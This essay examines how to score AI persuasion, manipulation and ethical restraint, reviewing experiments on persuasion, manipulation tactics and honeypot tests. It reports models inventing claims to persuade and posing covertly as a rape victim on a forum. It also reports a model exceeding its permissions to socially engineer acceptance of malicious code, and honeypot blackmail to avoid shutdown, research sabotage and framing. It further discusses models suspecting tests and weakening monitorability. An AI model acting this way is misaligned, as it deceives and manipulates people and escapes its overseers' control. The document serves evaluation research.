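
To get full credit, a model has to complete three steps:

1. It has to notice the specific signals that the task names.
2. It has to show explicitly, in its speech or private reasoning, that it understands them.
3. It has to change its approach because of that understanding.

A sensible change of approach without the second step doesn't count. This rule is meant to exclude lucky guesses, which makes sense in a test of adaptation, but it causes double counting if a composite also scores interpretation separately.

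Suppose a model interprets people correctly 80% of the time and adapts well in 75% of those cases. It scores 80 for interpretation and 0.80 × 75 = 60 for adaptation. If its interpretation score rises to 90, its adaptation score rises to 67.5, although it is no better at adapting. If each component has a weight of 25%, the total rises by 0.25 × (10 + 7.5), or about 4.4 points, instead of 2.5. This gives interpretation an effective weight of nearly 44%, or more if persuasion also depends on reading people correctly.

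Wan and colleagues' results show that the adaptation score depends strongly on the earlier steps. The average adaptation score was 31 when models worked directly from the pictures and 50 when they first described the pictures in words and then used the descriptions. Scores on the other three tasks changed by less than two points.

Poor image recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the pictures almost perfectly, yet its adaptation score was 72 with descriptions and only 34 without them. Wan and colleagues think that models can recognise the signals but often fail to use them in their decisions. The scoring rule may also contribute, because a model that has just put a signal into words is more likely to mention it in its reasoning, where the judges look for evidence of understanding. A model that adapted well without explaining why would lose points.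 All three judges agreed on only 56% of these scores, compared with at least 67% on each of the other tasks.

A tester could avoid the double counting by scoring adaptation only in cases where the model interpreted the person correctly. In the example above, the adaptation score would then stay at 75 when interpretation improved. But a model that understands only the easy cases would face an easier adaptation test than one that understands the hard ones. A cleaner solution is to tell every model what the person is feeling and score only how it uses that information. Both methods require separate results for each step, which a single pass-or-fail judgment doesn't provide.

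Restraint can also affect the other components. In some of Wan and colleagues' scenes, the model earns points for playing a character whose assigned style is to deceive, exaggerate or compete. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average on these role-playing tasks, 86 compared with an overall average of 94. After looking at individual cases, Wan and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it choose milder responses than the role required. In a composite that included both role-playing and restraint, this caution would lower the role-playing score and raise the restraint score, and the net effect would depend on how many manipulative characters the test included.

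## Experiments on persuading and manipulating people

AREG has models persuade one another, and PerSo has them pick the argument that changed someone's mind, but neither shows whether a model can change a person's mind. Two large sets of experiments measured this directly. Both also recorded how honest the models were while persuading, so they are the best evidence on what happens when a composite score adds persuasion and restraint together.

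### Measuring a change of opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with several statements of a political opinion, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The model was told to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

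A model's effect is the average final rating of the people it tried to persuade minus the average for a control group who had no such conversation. If the first group ends at 60 out of 100 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's ratings can drift when they answer the same question twice.

Conversations with an AI model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

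### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.50 points, probably because of post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Among models with their developers' own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. This gives some support to the idea of a persuasion score, because it suggests that the score would measure something besides general ability.

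The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. One method had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Another used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the person's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o.

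Finally, they varied the instructions. Telling the model to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best of the eight strategies. It produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points.

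Reading people and adapting to them are separate components of S partly because good persuaders seem to do both. In these conversations they contributed little to persuasion, much as skill at predicting others contributed little to winning in COMPACT. The number of checkable claims mattered more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions.

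### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
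|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time when given other instructions. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

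On this account, the false claims are a by-product and don't themselves persuade people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts, but this is weak evidence because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no visible additional effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable either, since the imitation training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

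### Adding persuasion to honesty

Suppose a tester combines persuasion with honesty and uses the share of accurate claims as the honesty score. Two systems can be compared using figures from Hackenburg and colleagues. In their average condition, the persuasive effect was 9.4 points and 84.0% of claims were accurate. They also estimated that choosing the model, instructions and training purely for persuasion would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 70.3% of claims accurate.

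The honesty score is already a percentage, but the tester has to decide how large a persuasive effect counts as 100%. The table shows two possible choices, both with equal weights.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, full marks at 20 points | 65.5 | 74.9 |
| Plain average, full marks at 100 points | 46.7 | 43.1 |
| Geometric mean, full marks at 20 points | 62.8 | 74.8 |
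| Geometric mean, full marks at 100 points | 28.1 | 33.4 |

With a plain average, the less accurate system scores higher whenever the effect required for full marks is below about 47 points. Most testers would set that requirement much lower, because even people who initially disagreed moved by only 26.5 points in the most persuasive condition.

The geometric mean also puts the less accurate system first, although it ranked the scrupulous System B above System A. It responds to proportional changes, and here persuasion rises by 69% while accuracy falls by only 16%, so the ranking is the same whatever level the tester chooses for full marks. To reverse it, the tester would have to raise the zero of the honesty scale so that a system with about half its claims accurate scores zero. This is reasonable, but the ranking then depends on exactly where the zero is. With the zero at 50% accuracy,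 the less accurate system is still narrowly ahead, and at 51% it is behind.

The share of accurate claims also doesn't show how many inaccurate ones people hear. Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, of which about 0.9 were inaccurate. Those in the most persuasive condition contained 22.1, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate, about seven times as many. People in that condition also heard about three times as many accurate claims, so they could conceivably end up better informed if they could tell which claims to believe.

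Requiring a minimum accuracy of, for example, 80% would exclude the most persuasive condition. But a model could meet that requirement by making very few checkable claims and using guilt or fear instead.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

Google DeepMind's researchers looked for tactics of that kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The model was Gemini 3 Pro. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

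- a chat with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to reach it
- a chat with a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent information
- a set of flip cards with arguments for one side and no AI

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted whether those who already leaned towards the model's side became more convinced, and whether those who leaned the other way changed sides. The researchers then asked participants to act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and put bonus money into the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser or give up bonus money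 for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues use "efficacy" for the success of these attempts and "propensity" for how often the model uses manipulative tactics. They used an LLM judge to look for eight tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear and guilt, disparaging an out-group, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception or their surroundings. They used the judge only for the policy experiments, where they had checked it against human ratings.

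The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The 30.3% rate mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The 8.8% rate is more informative because the model had been told not to deceive anyone. However, it still had a hidden goal, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

If manipulation worked, people should have changed their minds more often in the first condition than in the second.

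| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became more convinced | Both AI conditions beat the cards equally | Manipulation instructions did best, cards worst | AI without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
| Changed sides | Both AI conditions beat the cards equally | Both AI conditions beat the cards equally | Manipulation instructions did best |
| Took a step without paying | Both AI conditions beat the cards equally | No significant difference | No significant difference |
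| Committed money | No significant difference | Both AI conditions beat the cards equally | No significant difference |

"Equally" here means the researchers found no significant difference between the two AI conditions. In the policy experiments, more than three times as many replies contained a manipulative tactic when the AI was instructed to manipulate, but there was no detectable gain on any of the four outcomes. In finance and health, the instructions helped on one outcome each.

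People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The cause could also run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting.

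So propensity doesn't predict efficacy, at least for this one model, and a composite that used only one of them would be misleading. On outcomes alone, the two versions of Gemini look the same in the policy experiments, although one tried to manipulate people far more often. Multiplying frequency by success would also mislead, because a system that manipulates constantly but never succeeds would get a perfect score. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even when it fails. They call this process harm, as distinct from outcome harm. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Developers can measure a model's behaviour before release more easily than the harm it will cause afterwards.

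None of the eight tactics is simply making a false factual claim, so a model that gave people many dubious statistics, as the newer GPT-4o sometimes did, could still score well on avoiding manipulation. A model could also score well on accuracy while using guilt to persuade people. A restraint score therefore needs both studies' measures, and nobody has shown that the two are correlated.

### Other topics, other countries

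Gemini was most effective on finance, less so on policy and least on health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on one topic are weak evidence about the others. They suggest that the model's safety training made it more cautious about health, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The comparison may also be partly responsible, because the health flip cards, which carried purported quotes from focus group reviews, were unusually convincing, and the model was scored only on how much better it did than the cards.

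Every outcome on every topic also differed between at least two of the countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 were significant, while the UK and the US mostly resembled each other. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become more convinced but more likely to take action. They would therefore rank as harder to persuade on a test that measured only beliefs and easier on one that measured only actions. These comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, whoever asks them.

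The direction of an effect may carry over better than its size. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with human persuaders. AI did better on all ten policy issues, though its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was also significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 groups of participants they examined. But all ten issues were British policy questions and all the conversations had the same format, a much narrower range than Akbulut and colleagues covered.

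A buyer choosing a system for Indian patients would learn little from a persuasion score based on British voters. Averaging over many topics and countries doesn't solve this, because the average describes a mix that doesn't match any particular user's situation.

### Whether more persuasion is better

Even if a persuasion score held in every setting, it would not show whether a high score is good. The same skill can persuade a reluctant patient to see a doctor or a saver to make a bad investment. In the finance experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had the model promote a safe fund to some participants and a risky one to others, and counted success the same way for both.

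In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on arguing for what is true. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 11.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a version of the model without its safeguards, the figures were 12.1 and 13.6.

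Arguing for the truth had some advantages. With the stripped version, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims also more than reversed their effect. But people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, so a composite score that relied on user ratings would favour the misleading system.

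Costello and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective, but its arguments for them lost roughly two thirds of their effect. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the researchers' results, show how this change would affect two possible persuasion scores.

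| | Raising false belief | Lowering false belief | Average of the two | Lowering minus raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

When the developer adds this safeguard, a score that rewards any change of mind falls by more than a third, while a score that subtracts harmful persuasion from helpful persuasion rises more than sixfold. Whether a tester adds or subtracts harmful persuasion therefore matters more here than any choice of weights.

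These results also qualify the idea that false claims are only a by-product. In the political experiments there was usually a respectable case for either side, so a model could persuade people without inventing anything. Good evidence for a conspiracy theory is scarce, and the model lost most of its persuasive effect when it was instructed to be honest (though the instruction may also have made it argue less forcefully). Honesty therefore lowers a system's score on a persuasion test more when more of the positions it has to defend are false.

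### Counting only honest and helpful persuasion

Persuasion could stay in the composite but count only when it is truthful and serves the person being persuaded. A system would then earn points for persuading someone to get a medical check-up, but not for selling them a bad investment fund. This is better than counting every change of mind and may be enough for some purposes, but both conditions have problems.

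When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, the share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet those arguments still raised belief by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may explain some of that increase, but a model can also mislead by choosing true facts selectively, and checking claims one by one won't detect this.

Discarding every conversation that contains a false claim would also exclude a lot of good persuasion. In the truthful condition, conversations had about 12 substantive claims each, and 4.0% of the claims against conspiracies were false. If errors were spread at random, about 61% of those conversations would contain no false claim (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61), so the tester would discard nearly four in ten conversations that mostly left people better informed. Errors probably cluster, which would make the loss smaller. Discarding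 conversations also undermines the experiment, because a model may make up more claims when someone resists, and the remaining participants would then no longer be comparable with the control group. It is safer to set a minimum accuracy for the system as a whole and then measure its effect on all participants.

Deciding what serves the person is harder. Experts can usually judge this for a false conspiracy theory or a prescribed medicine, but not for most of the 707 political issues, and a tester who scored arguments for one side as beneficial would be taking a political position. The people in the conversation are poor judges too. In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. A tester could ask people months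 later whether they were glad to have changed their minds, which would at least judge the change by their own standards, but someone who still believes a falsehood may well be glad.

Counting persuasion only when it is honest also changes what the composite measures. A dishonest system loses points for both persuasion and restraint, which gives restraint more effective weight than the formula states. The score would also mislead a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a system could be in the wrong hands, because a system that is very good at promoting falsehoods would get zero for persuasion. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies in Costello and colleagues' tests, but that refusal doesn't show how persuasive it would be if someone removed the safeguards.

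A score for honest, helpful persuasion is therefore feasible where experts agree on the right answer, such as in helping patients take their medicine. It would be sensible to include in a contract for a health service. But it is too narrow to measure persuasion in general, and the differences between topics give little reason to expect it to apply to other topics.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, with separate measurements for each. Gausen works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Akbulut and colleagues also prefer separate results and describe single scores for manipulation as "uninterpretable".

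### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary life

How persuasive current AI is depends heavily on the setting in which researchers measure it. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's studies, which had over 80,000 participants in total, and concludes that AI can be more persuasive than human experts in short text conversations.

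Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments are the strongest evidence that AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

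The AI systems' advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against them. The design of the chat window could therefore change the same model's persuasion score by about 4 points, nearly as much as the gap between AI and the debaters.

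Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new decision about donating four and a half months after the first, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a topic that someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to complete weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip, for four weeks. In the third week, participants discussed social media with it, and a version instructed to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with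 a balanced version. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, on subjects of their own choice, for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

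Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

Velez and colleagues attribute the covert chatbot's small effect mainly to how seldom it had a chance to bring up basic income. Only 60% of the people in the covert group had even one conversation that mentioned it, even with a daily economics story and suggested topics on the home page. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on the 60% was about 0.034/0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were brief by design, and brief mentions evidently don't persuade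 people much.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, roughly four times the covert effect. The study also covers only one issue, and a company willing to annoy its users could push harder.

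Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a worthwhile saving for a campaign, but a much smaller advantage than the laboratory results might suggest.

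*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, addresses the same conflict. Linch's best guess is that AI persuasion is somewhere between the level of the median person and the median professional. This is lower than the experiments imply, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI visibly has in the world and defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, shaping what large numbers of people pay attention to, and outright deception. Linch also doubts that the donation result applies to larger gifts, since people were deciding what to do with less than a pound.

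But experiments can understate persuasion too, and Linch gives an example from ChangeMyView, the forum behind PerSo. When OpenAI's contractors rated arguments written by GPT-4o, they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o post secretly on the forum itself, where it reached the 98th percentile of users. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The two percentiles come from different methods, so the lies may not explain the gap, but a manipulative system can use such tactics, which a properly run experiment has to exclude.

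In that case and in nearly all the experiments, someone had told the model to persuade. The AI Security Institute's review mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model tried to manipulate someone without being told to. While working on a cybersecurity challenge, the model went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A persuasion test measures how well a model persuades when told to, so it would not have shown that this model would try to persuade someone on its own.

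## Scoring ethical restraint

In the composite S, only the restraint score, E, could show whether a system would manipulate someone on its own initiative, and a single figure for E assumes that ethical conduct is one quality. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, a working paper from Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center, propose four parts for what they call ethical-moral intelligence, and allow that there may be more:

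- Expertise means knowing about moral questions and giving credible reasons for an answer.
- Sensitivity means noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, even when the user hasn't asked about one.
- Coherence means making choices that match one's stated beliefs.
- Transparency means being open about the values and reasoning behind an answer.

Models already do well on expertise. Hubbard and colleagues cite a study in which Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. But they warn that "one's competence does not guarantee one's character", and most of their framework concerns competence. Their human version of ethical-moral intelligence includes ethical self-regulation, the component closest to restraint. They leave it out for AI, along with kindness and forgiveness, because AI systems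 have no emotions. Leaving out self-regulation seems unnecessary, since a system can refrain from lying without feeling guilty.

Hubbard and colleagues also describe the parts as steps in making a moral decision, which is a reason not to average them. Suppose a model identifies the right answer in 95% of cases, detects the moral issue in 90% and acts on its own judgment in 40%. The average is 75%, but if the steps are independent, the model completes all three in only 34% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40).

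### Tragic trade-offs

Hubbard and colleagues have so far tested only sensitivity, using an experiment that the psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner designed for people. The experiment relies on "sacred" values, such as human safety, which people are reluctant to trade for ordinary gains. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against higher profits. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as a better-paid job against a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both. People find tragic trade-offs the hardest and taboo ones the easiest. They split roughly evenly between the options in tragic and routine trade-offs.

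In April 2025 Hubbard and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced. They ran each model 15 times, for 60 trials. In every trial the model faced one trade-off of each type, rated how difficult the decision was, and marked its choice on a sliding scale.

| | Tragic | Routine | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty rating | 4.69 | 4.93 | 2.30 |
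| Trials favouring the first option | 52 | 26 | 60 |
| Trials at the midpoint | 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Trials favouring the second option | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The models rated tragic trade-offs about as difficult as routine ones, but decided them almost as uniformly as taboo ones. In one version, they nearly always put workers' safety ahead of reducing pollution, and in the other, they nearly always put flood prevention ahead of job training. Hubbard and colleagues argue that the models appear to agonise and then favour the same values almost every time, and that this would be a sign of duplicity in a person.

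That conclusion is too strong. A decision can be hard even for someone who always makes it the same way, like a doctor who follows a fixed rule about which patient to treat first. The comparison with people is also misleading, because 15 runs of one model amount to one participant. The even split among humans came from different people disagreeing, and one person who took the test 15 times would probably give much the same answer each time. In effect the study has four AI participants, and if each were equally likely to favour either side, all four would agree on a given dilemma one time in eight.

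The order of the options may matter too. Even in the routine trade-offs, the models picked the first option in 26 of the 29 trials where they made a choice, and the paper mentions no version with the order reversed. Some of the apparent moral rigidity could therefore be a preference for the first option.

The results also show that an ethics score depends heavily on what the tester measures. GPT-4o reproduced the human order of difficulty in 13 of its 15 trials and Claude in only one, so a score based on similarity to people would put GPT-4o far ahead. Yet their average choices in the tragic trade-offs were close, at 2.66 and 2.40 on the sliding scale.

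Hubbard and colleagues don't think anyone can build a definitive benchmark for how ethical a system is. They suggest instead that a system earn a separate badge for each underlying competence, after tests in several situations. A hospital or court could then require the badges it needs. Separate badges prevent a high score on one competence from making up for a low score on another, but each badge needs a pass mark, which is as hard to justify as any other minimum score. A badge could also go out of date quickly. Hubbard and colleagues mention an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw it. A badge earned before that update would not have reflected the change.

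### Ethical competence beside persuasive skill

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats ethics differently, as one of 32 social and emotional skills in a psychological inventory. The inventory groups persuasive skill with leadership and conversation under "social engagement", and ethical competence with teamwork and the capacity to trust others under "cooperation". It defines ethical competence as upholding moral standards, even in difficult or ambiguous situations, while considering how one's actions affect other people.

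Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories for the benchmark. In one task, a model plays the main character and picks a line of dialogue at each fork, and its choices decide whether the character achieves a goal. In the other, it answers 2,493 multiple-choice questions about which line shows a particular ability. Chen and colleagues shuffled each question's options three times and took the majority answer, which guards against the order effect that may have influenced the Harvard results.

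On the English questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75.6% for ethical competence and 78.1% for persuasive skill. Human participants averaged 80.5% and 88.4%, and the weakest model, Baichuan2-7B, scored 46.8% and 41.2%. Across all 28 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, calculated from the published results. Taken at face value, this is good evidence for averaging them, because models that are better at one are nearly always better at the other.

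But the questions only test whether a model can recognise ethical behaviour, which a con artist could do as easily as an honest person. Both scores also come from the same kind of question. Chen and colleagues found that larger models do better on these questions, so much of the correlation between the scores probably reflects general ability. In Hubbard and colleagues' terms, the benchmark measures expertise, the part of ethics that is least informative about character.

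### A skill or a limit

The two papers point to a deeper disagreement about whether ethics is a skill, like teamwork, or a limit on how someone may use their skills. If it is a skill, averaging it with others is no stranger than averaging a pupil's marks in different subjects, but if it is a limit, an average misrepresents it.

There is a good case for calling ethical restraint a skill. Even without a harmful goal, a system can humiliate someone with a joke or terrify a patient by describing a small risk badly. Avoiding this takes perception and practice, and some people are better at it than others. Simple rules also fail when every option sacrifices something important and somebody has to judge which loss is worse. The quality of these judgments varies by degree, so a graded score seems to suit ethical restraint better than a pass or fail.

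The case for a limit starts from what persuasion is worth. An average counts every extra point of persuasion as a gain, but a persuasive swindler does more damage than a clumsy one. Suppose that E is the percentage of a system's persuasion attempts that are honest, and that each dishonest attempt does as much harm as an honest one does good. The net value of the system's persuasion is then:

P × (2E − 100) / 100

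System A, with 95 for persuasion and 25 for restraint, scores −47.5, while System B, with 65 and 90, scores +52. When restraint is below 50, each extra point of persuasion lowers the score, whereas a plain average of the four components would raise it by a quarter of a point. A weighted average with positive weights can't raise one system's score for being persuasive and lower another's, and neither can a geometric mean.

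The second argument is more convincing for a score like S. Behaving well takes skill, but that doesn't mean the skill can offset a lack of scruples, or that strength in one area makes up for dishonesty in another. Even among ordinary skills, a surgeon's steady hand doesn't make up for ignorance of anatomy. A tester could reasonably average several measures of ethical skill, such as noticing a moral issue and explaining it well, but should set a separate minimum standard for whether the system deceives people. SOTOPIA partly does this by using a social-rules score that can only take points away, but it then averages that score with all the others.

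### Training on the test

Neither view helps unless test results predict how a system behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined this using three honeypots, which are fictional scenes that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the first, an AI agent learns from company emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the second, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime.

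The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three scenes. They chose this model because its initial training took place before the test was published, so it couldn't have read about the scenes.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
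| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A small set of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks nothing like the test. It still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about honeypots. The reasons given in the advice seem to explain this result. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%.

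A restraint score based on these three scenes would rate the last two versions equally, but the version that had learned from advice did best on a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept out of the training. Training directly on cases like the test lowered misconduct in the test but not on the separate audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

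They report the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenes like these and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenes. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

The experiments give the skill view some support. Models that had learned to reason better about ethics behaved better, even in unfamiliar settings. In another experiment, versions that could recall more of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test, so knowledge and conduct were related. But one company trained all of these versions, and the ones that knew the constitution best had generally been trained on the most documents about good behaviour. A model that learned ethics to pass an exam might not show the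 same link.

Small changes in setting altered the results. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Many companies give their assistants other names, so a score measured under the name Claude might overstate how ethically a customer's product behaves. Kutasov and colleagues also attribute much of the original misconduct to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training worked well enough for chatbots but didn't carry over to agents that could send emails and use other tools.

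The audits are also tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that a score of zero guarantees safety. Even if a system does nothing wrong in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its rate of misconduct is below about 1%. An assistant with a million conversations a day could stay under that rate and still misbehave in thousands of them.

### Models that suspect a test

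A restraint score should describe what a system does when nobody is checking, but current models often suspect they are being tested. For instance, a hypothetical model might consider in 96% of its trials that it could be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

With so much suspicion, E would mostly measure how the system behaves when it thinks it may be being observed. Scoring only the other trials wouldn't help much. Out of 1,000 trials, 40 would remain, and if the system misbehaved in a tenth of them, the standard error would be nearly 5 percentage points instead of about 1. Those 40 also wouldn't be a random sample, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are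 weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, so unspoken suspicion may become harder to detect too.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that its score is wrong, because it might behave the same way regardless. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. In both settings, the models had to decide during long tasks how to handle a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test.

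Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A low score may therefore mean that a model misunderstood what the test was for.

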